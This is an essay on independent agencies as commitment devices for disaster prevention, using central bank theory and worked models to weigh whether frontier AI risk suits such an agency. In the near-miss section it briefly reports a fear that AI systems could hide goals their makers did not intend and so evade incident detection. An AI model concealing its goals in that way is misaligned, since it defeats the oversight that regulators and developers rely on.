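# Independent agencies as a way to commit governments to preventing catastrophes, including AI catastrophes

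## Why elected governments may under-prepare for rare disasters

An independent agency is a public body whose leaders cannot be freely directed or dismissed by elected politicians. Central banks are the familiar example. In many countries the legislature sets a goal for inflation, and unelected officials choose the interest rate. One proposal for dealing with rare disasters copies this arrangement, so that people who do not need votes make part of the decision about protection. Some of its advocates are now thinking of catastrophes that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) might cause, but most of the evidence comes from floods, storms and earthquakes.

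The proposal responds to electoral short-termism, the tendency of elected governments to undervalue benefits that arrive after the next election. This tendency should be strongest for low-probability risks, meaning severe harms with a small chance of occurring in any given year, because protection costs money now and may not bring a visible benefit for decades. People who make this argument often conflate three explanations. Voters may reward politicians for disaster relief but not for prevention. Politicians may not look past the next election. Governments, elected or not, may adopt a sound plan and then keep putting it off. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another.

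### Voters who reward relief and overlook prevention

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined county-level data on federal spending, disaster damage and presidential votes in the United States for the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They classified disaster spending in each federal programme as either relief, which pays for losses after the event, such as farmers' ruined crops, or preparedness, which pays for protection beforehand, such as flood control works or earthquake contingency plans. For each election they counted spending over the preceding three years. They compared each county with itself in other years and controlled for changes that affected the whole country, so that neither a county's permanent exposure to hurricanes nor a national swing against the president could produce the result.

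From 1985 to 2004, natural disasters in the United States caused an average of $16.5 billion in damage a year, in 2008 dollars. The federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief, nearly sixteen times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra found that counties that received more preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles suffered less disaster damage. A 1% rise in this spending was associated with about 0.105% less damage. Because damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, that reduction was worth about $49 million, while the extra spending cost $6.7 million. This works out to $7.37 of avoided damage per dollar within a single cycle. Levees keep working after the cycle ends, so the total comes to about $15 per dollar, assuming 4% interest and 6% annual wear.

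The standard error on the estimate is large enough that the single-cycle return could plausibly lie between about $1.60 and $13. The estimate is also an average over past projects, and Healy and Malhotra point out that the next project would return less if governments fund the most urgent ones first. Still, others have reached similar figures. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) cites a U.S. Chamber of Commerce estimate of $13 saved per dollar, which counts economic costs and cleanup as well as damage.

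In counties where disaster relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Relief won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it funded collective purposes such as debris removal.

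Federal spending shifted from preparedness toward relief, which is consistent with these incentives. The government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief in the 1988 election cycle and 5 cents in the 2004 cycle. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told Healy and Malhotra that the shift came partly from criticism after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew, which focused on failures to help victims.

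Other research on American elections partly fits this picture. Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied presidential and gubernatorial elections from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punish leaders for severe weather damage but respond far more strongly to what officials do about it. Heersink, Jenkins, Olson and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Disasters, ‘Partisan Retrospection,’ and U.S. Presidential Elections*, found that the president's party lost votes after disasters in counties that were safe for the other party, but not in its own safe counties. On that evidence, presidents have little to fear electorally from disasters that strike their own supporters.

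Survey evidence suggests that voters want prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021. When asked to choose, 69% put prevention ahead of relief and 20% put relief first. The survey also described a governor seeking re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

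Gilens and colleagues looked for the same preference in real votes. They found eleven state referendums on disaster preparedness, of which voters passed nine (82%), compared with 75% of legislative referendums generally. One more defeat would have put the rate below 75%, so these results are evidence at most that prevention is about as popular as other causes.

The two sets of findings can both be right. The experimenters told every respondent what the governor had done, but a voter who lives behind a new levee may never hear about it. Gilens and colleagues suspect that voters do not hear about prevention because reporters arrive after the disaster, and politicians who think voters care mainly about relief do not advertise their prevention work. They cite a survey in which state legislators wrongly believed this about their constituents. Healy and Malhotra's claim that voters are "interested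 only in the cure" is therefore probably too strong. A safer claim is that voters do not reward prevention they do not know about.

Short, who co-wrote the survey, told Georgia Tech that a backlash against prevention spending is unlikely if, among other things, the spending is not wasteful. Voters often cannot tell whether it is. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty 2019) presents a formal model in which voters cannot observe politicians' motives and must guess why an incumbent wants to spend.

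A hypothetical example shows how that can go wrong. Suppose that one politician in five is self-serving and would use a large prevention budget to enrich friends. A quarter of the self-serving politicians propose a large budget, as does one in a hundred of the honest ones. A politician who proposes a large budget then has an 86% chance of being self-serving. For one who proposes a small budget, the chance is 16%, slightly better than the 20% for an unknown challenger. A sensible voter therefore votes out politicians who propose large budgets and keeps those who propose small ones, even knowing that the small budgets are too small. Honest politicians see this and avoid proposing large budgets.

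In the equilibrium of Gailmard and Patty's model, fully rational voters also re-elect under-spenders at very high rates and would punish anyone who spent more. The model shows that governments can under-invest in prevention even when voters are neither stupid nor impatient, but it doesn't show how common the mechanism is. The survey evidence leans somewhat against it, since respondents did not find the risk of misspent funds an especially good reason to prefer relief to prevention.

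### Politicians whose horizon ends at the next election

A disaster with a 1% chance of striking in any year has about a 4% chance of striking within a four-year term and roughly a 40% chance within fifty years. A $1 billion dike that would prevent $20 billion of damage in such a disaster would save an average of $0.2 billion a year. Ignoring interest, that comes to $10 billion over fifty years, ten times the cost, but $0.8 billion over a four-year term, so a leader who counts only the savings before the next election would see a loss.

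Leaders' short horizons are a separate problem from voters' neglect, though each makes the other worse. A short horizon would do little harm if voters rewarded leaders today for protection in 2050. Even a president in a final term, who no longer needs votes, may leave a dike for a successor to build, because the flood will most likely come after the president leaves office.

There is little evidence on how far short terms in office drive disaster policy. Healy and Malhotra found that preparedness projects begun and finished within one presidential term, for which the incumbent could claim credit, earned no more votes than other projects. Longer terms alone would therefore probably not change much. Politicians' beliefs about voters seem to matter too. Research cited by Gilens and colleagues found that local politicians in Canada were more supportive of long-term investment if they thought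 that voters look beyond the short term.

### Plans that every government makes and then postpones

Some delay would happen even if voters were attentive and terms were long. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is the best choice at the time it is made but is no longer preferred when it is time to carry it out. Disaster protection is prone to this problem because the added risk from waiting one more year always seems small. In the year when work on a dike should begin, the money competes with hospitals and tax cuts, and a year's delay adds only a 1% risk of a flood. The government can make the same argument the next year, and fifty such delays add up to a flood risk of about 40%. Economists developed the formal model of this problem for interest rates, and that work provides much of the support for the idea of an independent central bank.

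After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, for example, the federal government expanded its work on the city's flood protection, including its levees. Healy and Malhotra record that the completion date moved from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. They attribute such delays to fading impetus but do not test that explanation against others, such as cost or engineering problems.

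Public concern fades after a disaster. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two polls asked slightly different questions, but that can hardly explain such a large drop.

### Handing over the decision

The proposed remedy is a commitment device, an arrangement made now that makes a plan harder to abandon later, such as a savings account that charges a penalty for early withdrawal. It relies on delegation, in which a legislature transfers a defined decision to another body, as when a city council lets health inspectors decide which restaurants must close. An independent agency is a body with delegated powers whose decision-makers cannot be freely directed or dismissed by elected politicians. For example,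 the governor of an independent central bank can raise interest rates a month before an election and keep the job.

Insulation means the legal and financial features that protect an agency from political pressure. A football referee is insulated when the league pays the fee and neither club can demand a replacement. Insulation is a matter of degree. Callander (2025) notes in *Regulating AI* that the legislature always oversees a US agency, and that the agency gets part of its protection from rules such as the Senate filibuster, under which most bills need a super-majority to pass. Congress can overrule the agency, but usually needs more than a simple majority in the Senate to do so.

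Delegation could prevent postponement if overruling the agency hurts politicians more than another year's delay would benefit them. It could also lengthen the horizon for the decisions the legislature delegates, since officials with long terms and no campaign to run have less reason to ignore what happens after the next election. But it cannot make voters reward prevention. Politicians must still create the agency, fund it and resist abolishing it, and they earn no more votes for that than for building a levee. This matters more for an agency that builds flood defences, which needs a large appropriation every year, than for one that issues binding rules to companies, which needs far less public money and so has to ask for support less often. Voters in Gailmard and Patty's model would become less suspicious of spending only if they believed that the agency's officials had nothing to gain from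 it.

Applying this argument to AI means extrapolating from evidence about more familiar disasters. In Healy and Malhotra's data, 95% of the county records show at least one event with $50,000 or more of damage in the three years before an election, so these voters were familiar with disasters. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate the return on a dollar spent on prevention, and voters would probably find prevention even harder to notice. They may also overestimate its cost. *Preferences for Prevention* (2023) describes an experiment with real payoffs in which people assumed that expensive problems have expensive solutions, and an AI catastrophe would be extremely expensive.

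If Callander is right, delay does extra damage when the technology is new. Regulators learn what a new technology does mainly by watching people use it, so waiting for better knowledge is reasonable. But in the meantime the industry grows and uses its money to gain political influence. As a warning, Callander cites the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor of the 2024 US election cycle. By the time policymakers know which rules they want, they may no longer be able to pass them. Callander suggests an independent agency as one way to keep the industry's market power out of politics. He would prefer the legislature to opt for one early, although he concedes that the industry may then capture it.

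## How delegation creates commitment: the central bank model

Callander's suggestion works only if an agency can hold out against politicians who would rather wait. Economists studying interest rates worked out how that might happen. Ioannidou, Kokas and colleagues (2026) write that central bank independence emerged in the late 1980s as a way to take monetary policy away from elected politicians, whose desire for re-election could push up inflation. The theory behind it is about a decade older and used a flood plain as one of its first examples.

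*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott 1977) describes a flood plain where society would be better off if nobody built houses, but where levees are worth their cost once houses exist. The government could announce that it will never build levees. People would live elsewhere if they believed this, but they know that the government will prefer to protect the houses once they are there. So people build houses, and then the government builds levees. The paper's remedy is a law against building in the plain. As this example shows, a government sometimes needs to commit itself to protecting people less.

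Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, at every date, it is the best choice given past events and given that later governments will choose in the same way. They show that a consistent policy can be worse than a plan the government makes in advance and keeps. Their other example is patents. Once an invention exists, people gain if anyone may copy it, but a government that cancelled patents for that reason would soon see few new inventions. In explaining its 2004 award to the two economists, the Nobel Prize committee listed tax rates among the policies their analysis covers.

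### Why nobody believes a promise of zero inflation

People who set wages and prices in advance have to guess future inflation. If inflation is higher than they guessed, unemployment falls for a while. Barro and Gordon built a model around this effect in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (1981), extending an example of Kydland and Prescott's. The government in the model shares the public's preferences. It wants unemployment below its normal level because taxes and unemployment benefits leave people working less than would be best for everyone.

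A compact version of the model gives the government a yearly loss, which it tries to keep small:

loss = π² + λ(b(π − πᵉ) − k)²

Here π is inflation, and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they set wages. Each point of surprise inflation raises employment by b points. The government wants employment to be k points above normal, and λ is the weight it gives that goal relative to low inflation.

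By the time the government chooses π, people have set their wages, so πᵉ is a fixed number. A little more inflation adds to the first term and, by raising employment, takes something off the second. The loss is smallest where the two effects cancel out:

π = λb(k − b(π − πᵉ))

The public can do this calculation too. Expectations therefore rise until they match what the government will do. The surprise, π − πᵉ, is then zero, which leaves:

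π = λbk

Economists call this the inflation bias. Suppose that b is 1, k is 4 and λ is 0.5. If people expect no inflation, the government chooses 1.33%. If they expect 1.33%, it chooses 1.78%. Expected and actual inflation keep rising until both reach 2%, where the government has no reason to go higher and its loss is 12. If the government could bind itself to zero inflation, its loss would be 8, with the same employment. But if people trusted a promise of zero inflation and the government broke it, the loss would be only 5.33. The public can see that temptation, so it doesn't trust the promise.

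Kydland and Prescott stress that the government in this model takes the whole future into account. The problem arises because nothing makes future policymakers consider how their choices affect what people expect today.

The bias depends on k. The economist Alan Blinder has argued that policymakers do not try to push output above its normal level, which would make both k and the bias zero. Bilbiie (2006), in *Deus ex machina*, cites this argument but adds that commitment would still help, because a central bank that cannot commit also responds to economic shocks in the wrong proportions.

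Concern for its reputation might keep a government honest without any new institution. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, studied a government that loses the public's trust for one year if it cheats. In their example, the gain from breaking a promise of zero inflation this year exactly equals the loss next year. Any government that cares less about next year than about this one therefore gains by cheating, so reputation cannot support zero inflation. It can support a rate between zero and the full bias, and the less the government cares about the future, the closer that rate is to the full bias.

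### Appointing someone with different priorities

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed putting monetary policy in the hands of an official who cares more about inflation than society does. In the example above, an official whose λ is 0.1 instead of 0.5 would produce inflation of 0.4% instead of 2%. Society's loss, still calculated with a λ of 0.5, falls from 12 to 8.16, almost as low as under a perfect commitment to zero inflation.

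Rogoff's official responds less to shocks. Suppose a jump in oil prices cuts employment by three points after people have set their wages. An official who shared society's priorities would allow one extra point of inflation, which would restore one of the three lost points of employment. Rogoff's official would allow only 0.27 points of extra inflation, which would restore 0.27 points of employment.

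Rogoff therefore concluded that the ideal official gives inflation a large but finite weight. In the example, the official with a λ of 0.1 does better than one with society's priorities unless the standard deviation of shocks is above 6.6 points. An official with a λ of zero, who cares only about inflation, would remove the last 0.4 points of inflation but would do worse than the official with a λ of 0.1 if the standard deviation were above 1.4 points.

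Lars Svensson showed in *Optimal Inflation Targets, `Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* that, in simple cases, a government can avoid this trade-off by keeping an official with ordinary priorities and setting an inflation target below the rate it wants. In the example, with a bias of 2%, a target of −2% gives zero inflation, and the official still responds fully to shocks.

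In both designs politicians keep some control over the goal. Debelle and Fischer, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be*, distinguish goal independence, the freedom to decide what monetary policy is for, from instrument independence, the freedom to decide how to achieve it. When they wrote in 1994, New Zealand's central bank had a contract with the government that set its goal precisely, and the bank chose the means. In a later Reserve Bank of Australia speech, *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, Debelle recalled their conclusion that inflation is likely to be better controlled when the government sets the goal and the bank chooses the means. That arrangement suits inflation because anyone can check the inflation rate, but an agency that prevents catastrophes has no comparable measure.

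### A programme that every government leaves to the next

Unlike with inflation, a government doesn't need to surprise anyone to gain from postponing flood protection. The problem is that each government values the present more than its predecessors wanted it to. Kydland and Prescott mention a model of this kind, by Phelps and Pollak (1968), in which successive generations have conflicting preferences.

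Suppose that a programme costs 1 now and averts an expected loss of 2 in five years. The government discounts the future by 3% a year, so that a benefit next year counts for 0.97 of the same benefit today. It also counts everything after this year at half its value, perhaps because the next election will be over by then. Its options are worth:

- start now: −1 + ½ × 2 × 0.97⁵ = −0.14
- start next year: ½ × (−0.97 + 2 × 0.97⁶) = +0.35
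- never start: 0

Starting next year looks best because the delay halves the cost as well as the benefit. But next year the cost will be immediate again, and the new government will face the same three numbers. A government that foresees this still won't start, because starting now is worth −0.14, which is worse than never starting. So the programme never begins, even though every government thinks it should begin next year. Without the halving, starting now would be worth +0.72.

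A law can break the cycle by obliging next year's government to start, which is worth +0.35 to this year's government. Next year's government will dislike the law, because obeying it is worth −0.14 to them. They would gain 0.49 by amending the law to delay the start by one more year, or 0.14 by repealing it if repeal would end the programme for good. The law therefore holds only if the lost parliamentary time, bad publicity or lost votes from changing it would outweigh the gain.

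In this example, a government that counted the future at more than 0.58 of its value would start the programme without any law. A government that gave the future less weight would not start, but it would vote to bind its successor as long as that weight was above zero. If the weight was zero, the law would be worth nothing to the government, and it would make no effort to pass one. Delegation can therefore help only if politicians care at least somewhat about what happens after the next election.

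Governments can also delay passing the law itself. If passing it takes effort equivalent to more than 0.02, a fiftieth of the programme's cost, this year's government would slightly rather its successor passed the law next year. It will wait if it trusts its successor to do so. If it expects its successors to wait too, it will pass the law now, provided the effort is equivalent to less than 0.35.

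An agency could take the place of the law. Officials who did not discount future costs and benefits by half would value the programme at +0.72 and start it at once. This year's government would not want that, because an immediate start is worth −0.14 to it. It would rather create an agency whose powers begin next year. The politicians most willing to set up a strong regulator may therefore be those who expect its first costly decisions to come after their next election.

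### Why politicians give up power

Politicians who delegate know that they will sometimes dislike the results. In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, Rogoff describes a Congress that complains about high interest rates once people have set their wages, then reappoints the same central banker because doing so keeps inflation expectations low for the next year.

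Governments also want to borrow cheaply. Inflation erodes the real value of a government's debts, so lenders who expect it will ask for higher interest. Barro and Gordon (1983) put the American public debt at about $1 trillion in 1981, so one extra percentage point of surprise inflation would have cut its real value by about $10 billion. Galle and Huq (2025) argue that courts are unlikely to make a government's promises to its creditors credible and that independent central banks are the most promising solution at present. A government that commits itself to low inflation can soon borrow at lower interest, but one that commits itself to flood protection usually gets no such immediate reward.

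The political scientist Terry Moe offered a less flattering explanation in 1989. A party in office knows that its opponents may soon control any agency it creates, so it may restrict political control of the agency, including its own, to keep them from undoing its work. Rui de Figueiredo developed this idea into a formal model in 2002, in which the parties that expect to lose office are the ones that insulate their policies.

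Suppose an agency is worth 1 a year to a party when the party controls it and −1 when its opponents do. If neither side can control the agency, it is worth 0.4 a year to the party whoever governs. A party with an 80% chance of staying in office expects 0.6 from an agency it can control, so it keeps control. A party with a 40% chance expects −0.2, so it insulates the agency.

This motive does not require concern for the distant future. A party might protect a disaster agency simply because its opponents would close it. However, the same motive could lead a party friendly to industry to lock in weak rules. Moe also pointed out that opponents usually have some say in an agency's design and use it to add provisions that make the agency less effective.

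### Who can take the power back

The economist Bennett McCallum argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) that delegation relocates the problem without solving it. A government that is tempted to create inflation is also tempted to overrule or replace a central banker who refuses to create it. If the government can resist interfering with the central banker, it could presumably have resisted creating inflation in the first place.

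Some governments have legal powers to take back control from their central banks. *Executive Override of Central Banks* (Salib and Skinner 2020) compares those of the American and British treasuries. Rogoff discusses the view that a central bank is a "mere veil" that the government would brush aside whenever the two truly disagreed.

Bilbiie makes the objection stronger, because in his models the government would not even choose a good contract with its central banker, let alone enforce it. In the earlier example with a target of −2%, the government would prefer a higher target once people have set their wages expecting zero inflation. Bilbiie finds that making the contract harder to change only postpones the problem, unless the government is infinitely averse to changing it.

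Rogoff replies that postponement may be enough, because surprise inflation works only for a short time. If revoking a central bank's charter takes a year of hearings and debate, the government cannot use the revocation to exploit wages that people have already set. He adds that the legislature is rarely unanimous. Inflation helps debtors and hurts lenders, so someone usually wants to use the right to stall.

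*How Delegation Improves Commitment* (Perino 2008) summarises several results on when delegation works better than a promise. Jensen found that delegation has no effect unless overriding an official hurts the government more than breaking its own promise. Moser, and Keefer and Stasavage, found that delegation improves commitment where several political bodies with different preferences can each block a change. *Delegation of monetary policy* (Driffill and Rotondi 2003) calculates that the cost of reappointing a central banker lets a wider class of economies sustain zero inflation. This is compatible with Bilbiie's result, because a cost can strengthen a commitment without making it perfect.

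Perino's model starts from McCallum's assumption that abolishing an agency is no harder than repealing any other law. A government promises to pay a firm if it completes a project, such as a new technology. Once the firm has finished, the government would rather not pay. It can write the promise into law, and repealing that law costs as much as passing it. If that cost is 10, a promise to pay up to 10 is credible, and the firm will not rely on a promise of more.

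If the right payment is known from the start, handing the decision to an official changes nothing, as McCallum said. But if the project may turn out to be worth much less than expected, a fixed law could overpay, whereas an official can lower the payment. Because the government wastes less money, it finds a stronger commitment more attractive and spends more on making the arrangement hard to repeal. Delegation therefore improves commitment indirectly. Perino assumes that the official does not share the government's temptation to renege. The result also requires the official to respond at least somewhat to new information.

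Perino's argument fits disaster prevention fairly well, because the best protection against a flood or a new technology changes as people learn more. Where the right measure is already known, a statute that sets a date might do as well as an agency. Debelle and Fischer likewise argue that if a fixed rule were enough for monetary policy, a technical institute could apply it and nobody would need an independent central bank.

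How long the commitment has to last also depends on the programme. A government cannot postpone a dike it has already built, so the commitment has to last only until the work is done. A regulator that has to enforce safety rules every year repeatedly faces the temptation to relax its policy, as a central bank does.

### What happened where central banks became independent

Economists have tested the theory by scoring central bank laws on features such as who appoints the governor and for how long, and comparing the scores with inflation. Debelle and Fischer reviewed this research in 1994 and reported that industrialised countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation over ten-year periods. Alesina and Summers (1993) found that these countries also had steadier inflation, and that their growth was no lower and no more variable, so some economists called independence a free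 lunch.

The pattern does not extend to poorer countries. Debelle and Fischer report that when Cukierman added them to the sample in 1992, the relationship between legal independence and inflation changed sign and was no longer statistically significant. In a comparison of 72 countries published the same year, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti found that inflation in developing countries was related to how often the head of the central bank changed, not to the bank's legal independence. A long term set in law means little if governors keep leaving early.

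Debelle and Fischer also doubted that even rich countries could use central bank independence to lower inflation without any drawback. Between 1960 and 1992, inflation averaged 0.84% a quarter in Germany, which had one of the most independent central banks, and 1.19% in the United States. Average growth was the same in both countries, but its variance was 1.42 in Germany and 0.88 in the United States.

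| Episode of falling inflation | Lost output (% of GDP) | Fall in inflation (points) | Output lost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1980–84 | 16.2 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| Germany, 1981–86 | 21.2 | 6.0 | 3.6 |

Debelle and Fischer found that industrialised countries with more independent central banks lost more output in recessions. Adam Posen had separately found the same relationship. In theory, independence should have the opposite effect, because people who believe that a central bank will bring inflation down should ask for smaller wage rises, and inflation should then fall without much of a recession. Debelle and Fischer concluded that independent central banks had no extra credibility with workers and employers and had to prove their toughness repeatedly through tough policy.

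This is a bigger problem for the theory of inflation than for prevention. Preventing a flood depends on whether officials build the dike when politicians would rather wait, not on whether people believe in it. The German record suggests that officials insulated from politics can carry out an unpopular policy, although one country's experience cannot show that insulation was the reason.

Central bank independence may not have caused low inflation. Debelle and Fischer's own model implies that countries that dislike inflation more will choose more independent central banks, in which case public opinion could explain both. In *Declarations Are Not Enough*, Posen argued that the financial sector and other interests opposed to inflation bring about both independence and low inflation, and that a law granting independence achieves little without their backing. Hall gave Germany's industry-wide wage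 bargaining at least as much credit for low inflation as its central bank. But Havrilesky and Granato found that union power, left-leaning governments and the size of the public sector did not help to explain inflation once they had taken independence into account.

If Posen is right, a disaster agency would need defenders with money at stake, such as insurers or the owners of property at risk. A legislature could give the agency a central bank's legal structure, but it could not create those supporters by law.

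Evidence from within a single country avoids some of these problems, because attitudes to inflation and the structure of wage bargaining usually change slowly. Thomas Drechsel compiled records of meetings between American presidents and Federal Reserve officials, and used Richard Nixon's pressure on the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, to identify when such contact amounted to political pressure. He found that pressure for lower interest rates raised prices persistently and did not increase output, as the model of inflation bias predicts. Nixon got his way without changing the law or dismissing Burns, so even a clear ruling in *Trump v. Cook*, on a president's attempt to remove a Fed governor, would not prevent this kind of influence.

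## Whether the central bank model fits catastrophe prevention

The central bank model fits catastrophe prevention only as far as catastrophe prevention shares the conditions that help central banks. Drechsel could trace Nixon's pressure on the Federal Reserve because statisticians publish price figures every month. If a president pressured a dam inspector, the effect might not show for fifty years. Central banks also work mainly through one instrument, the interest rate, and can reverse a mistake within months. Economists broadly agree on the effects of interest rates, and few people see a rate rise as a transfer from one industry to another.

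### Which tasks suit unelected officials

Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), compare public decisions made by referendum, by an official who faces re-election, and by an official who cannot lose the job. In their model, officials know which policy is best and voters have only a rough idea, but officials may not share the public's interests.

Suppose that the popular policy is the right one 60% of the time and that 80% of officials share the public's interests. Over two decisions, referendums would get an average of 1.2 right, and an official with a secure job would get 1.6. Now suppose an elected official badly wants to stay in office, and voters cannot judge the first decision before the election. That official would follow public opinion on the first decision and personal preference on the second, and would get 1.4 right. If the popular policy were right 90% of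 the time, referendums would do best with 1.8 and the secure official worst with 1.6.

Elections work better when voters learn in time whether officials decided well. Suppose officials value staying in office twice as much as getting their own way once. In the model, they make the right decision, whatever they privately prefer, if voters have a better than even chance of learning before the election whether it was right. If the chance is below a quarter, they may simply follow public opinion. Voters will seldom learn in time that a dike is too weak, because it will seldom fail before the next election.

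Maskin and Tirole favour unelected officials where voters know little, information is expensive and feedback is slow, which describes disaster prevention well. But they conclude that elected officials should take the most important decisions, and that unelected officials should have less discretion than elected ones. Politicians deciding whether to go to war may care more about how history will judge them than about the next election, and so have less reason to pander. Voters can also remove politicians whose choices suggest that their interests differ from the voters' own. Maskin and Tirole would delegate technical work such as inspecting dams, but deciding whether a country should stop developing a technology is closer to deciding whether to go to war, which they would leave to elected officials.

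### How little a clean record proves

A legislature could give a safety agency a target like an inflation target, such as keeping the chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 a year, but nobody can observe that chance directly.

If the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 under a strict regulator and 1 in 1,000 under a lax one, the chance of forty years without a catastrophe is 99.6% under the strict regulator and 96.1% under the lax one. Someone who began by thinking a regulator equally likely to be strict or lax would, after forty years without a catastrophe, put the chance that it was strict at 50.9%. Reaching 95% would take about 3,270 such years. Meanwhile, the companies and taxpayers who pay for strictness notice the cost at once.

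A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence. If one or more happened within forty years, the same observer would become 91% sure that the regulator was lax, but the harm would already be done.

Weak evidence also weakens officials' incentives. Alesina and Tabellini's *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007) assumes that senior officials work hard to convince their professional peers that they are able, and that politicians work hard to get enough votes to win. Both groups make less effort when results depend heavily on luck. The paper concludes that this does not favour one group over the other, but its formulas imply that officials' incentives shrink faster. If luck makes the variance of results four times as large, the politician's incentive falls by half and the official's by three-quarters.

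This is a difficulty for an agency dealing with very rare events, though perhaps a smaller one than the formulas suggest. Alesina and Tabellini do not account for officials who care about the work itself, as people who choose a career in dam safety probably do.

### Counting near misses

Near misses, such as floods that stop just short of the top of a dike, are more common than disasters, so they give faster feedback. If there were 1,000 near misses for every disaster, the lax regulator would see about one near miss a year and the strict regulator about one a decade.

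| Record | Chance under the lax regulator | Chance under the strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| No disaster in 40 years | 96.1% | 99.6% |
| No near miss in 5 years | 0.7% | 60.7% |

Five years without a near miss would make the observer about 99% sure that the regulator was strict. Nuclear regulators already collect near-miss data. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Leadership Now Project, a US group of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reporting for AI.

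The number of near misses a regulator records depends on how thoroughly it looks for them. Suppose about one happens each decade under a strict regulator and about ten under a lax one. If the strict regulator hears about all of them and the lax one hears about one in ten, both will record about one a decade. If the legislature judges the agency by this number, officials have a reason not to look for near misses. Separate inspectors, or penalties for companies that hide incidents, would help.

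A harder problem for AI is that nobody knows how many near misses occur per catastrophe, or which incidents count as near misses. Rob Wiblin hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and argues for slowing AI development. He writes that the 2026 hacks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, were among the events that did most to build support for action in Congress. Some people see the hacks as a warning of catastrophe, but others could call them an ordinary security failure. Wiblin also fears that developers will build systems that can hide goals their makers did not intend. Such systems would produce few incidents to count until it was too late to prevent a catastrophe.

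Better measurement also makes elections work better. Maskin and Tirole point out that independent evaluators, such as the US General Accounting Office, raise the chance that voters learn how a decision turned out. This improves decisions only if the officials who make them can lose their jobs. Better near-miss reports therefore weaken the argument for taking decisions away from politicians because feedback is slow. The argument that politicians postpone prevention would remain, because a government can read a warning and still prefer to act next year.

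### Instruments and expertise

A central bank that raises interest rates too far can cut them a few weeks later, but a government cannot easily undo a dike. Flood protection also involves building rules, insurance and evacuation plans, which different departments control. Alesina and Tabellini, summarising a companion paper, argue that politicians do better where policies have to fit together, where people who lose out need compensation or where flexibility is valuable. They think independent officials do better where governments are tempted to abandon their plans or where vested interests have a lot at stake.

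Frontier AI has features from both lists. A regulator might have to require tests, restrict releases and set security standards against theft, and the right mix would change as the technology did. The companies it regulated would also have a great deal at stake. The regulator's strongest instrument, an order to pause, would be fairly easy to reverse, although a company might lose ground to competitors in the meantime. But a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, cannot take them back. A regulator that can delay releases therefore resembles a central bank in one respect, because it can correct excessive caution more easily than excessive leniency.

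Agreement among experts matters because peers have to judge the officials. Alesina and Tabellini expect professional peers to judge technically demanding work better than voters can. Engineers can judge work on flood defences because they have long records of river levels and broadly agree on how to use them. AI specialists disagree about whether the risk of catastrophe is high or negligible, so an official who imposed strict rules would look prudent to some and foolish to others. The choice of officials would therefore matter a great deal, and insulating them from politics would make a bad choice harder to correct.

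### Who gains and who pays

Alan Blinder worked for the president's Council of Economic Advisers before serving as vice chairman of the Federal Reserve's board from 1994 to 1996. The contrast between the two jobs led him to ask whether other policies should work like monetary policy. His *Is Government Too Political?* (1997) suggests looking at whether a decision is mainly technical or mainly a value judgement, whether it needs a long time horizon, and whether it affects most people in similar ways or favours particular groups.

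Blinder found that tax policy resembles monetary policy in most of these respects. Both are technically difficult, and both have costs that come before their benefits. The main difference is that the details of the tax code help or hurt identifiable groups. Interest groups do the most damage on such questions, which is a reason to hand them to experts. But deciding who should win and lose is a political judgement, so Blinder called this "a genuine dilemma."

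Blinder sketched an independent tax authority, without necessarily advocating one. Congress would decide what to tax and how much to redistribute, and the authority would work out the details, but Congress could take the power back at any time. Two years later the Business Council of Australia proposed a similar arrangement. Alesina and Tabellini noted in 2007 that governments very seldom delegate fiscal policy, and their model helps explain why. A politician who needs two votes out of three can share the available money between two voters and give the third nothing. Those two will then prefer the politician to a rival who might leave them out. An independent authority would remove that advantage.

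Delegation has sometimes worked even where there were clear losers. Congress could not agree which military bases to close, so it asked a commission to draw up a list and then voted on the whole list at once. In India, a non-political commission and a political one both distribute money among the states. Stuti Khemani found that the non-political commission's transfers were more consistent with fairness between states. In both cases the commissions had a fairly clear task, and politicians could gain from escaping blame or sharing the money by formula.

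Everyone benefits if an agency prevents a worldwide catastrophe, but the costs of prevention fall on particular groups. A dike that protects one town may take up another's farmland. Strict AI rules would cost a few companies and their investors a lot of money. An agency can handle these conflicts more easily if the legislature has already decided who will pay and whether to compensate them. Otherwise every safety decision is also a decision about money, and those who lose out will complain to politicians.

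### The carbon central bank that nobody built

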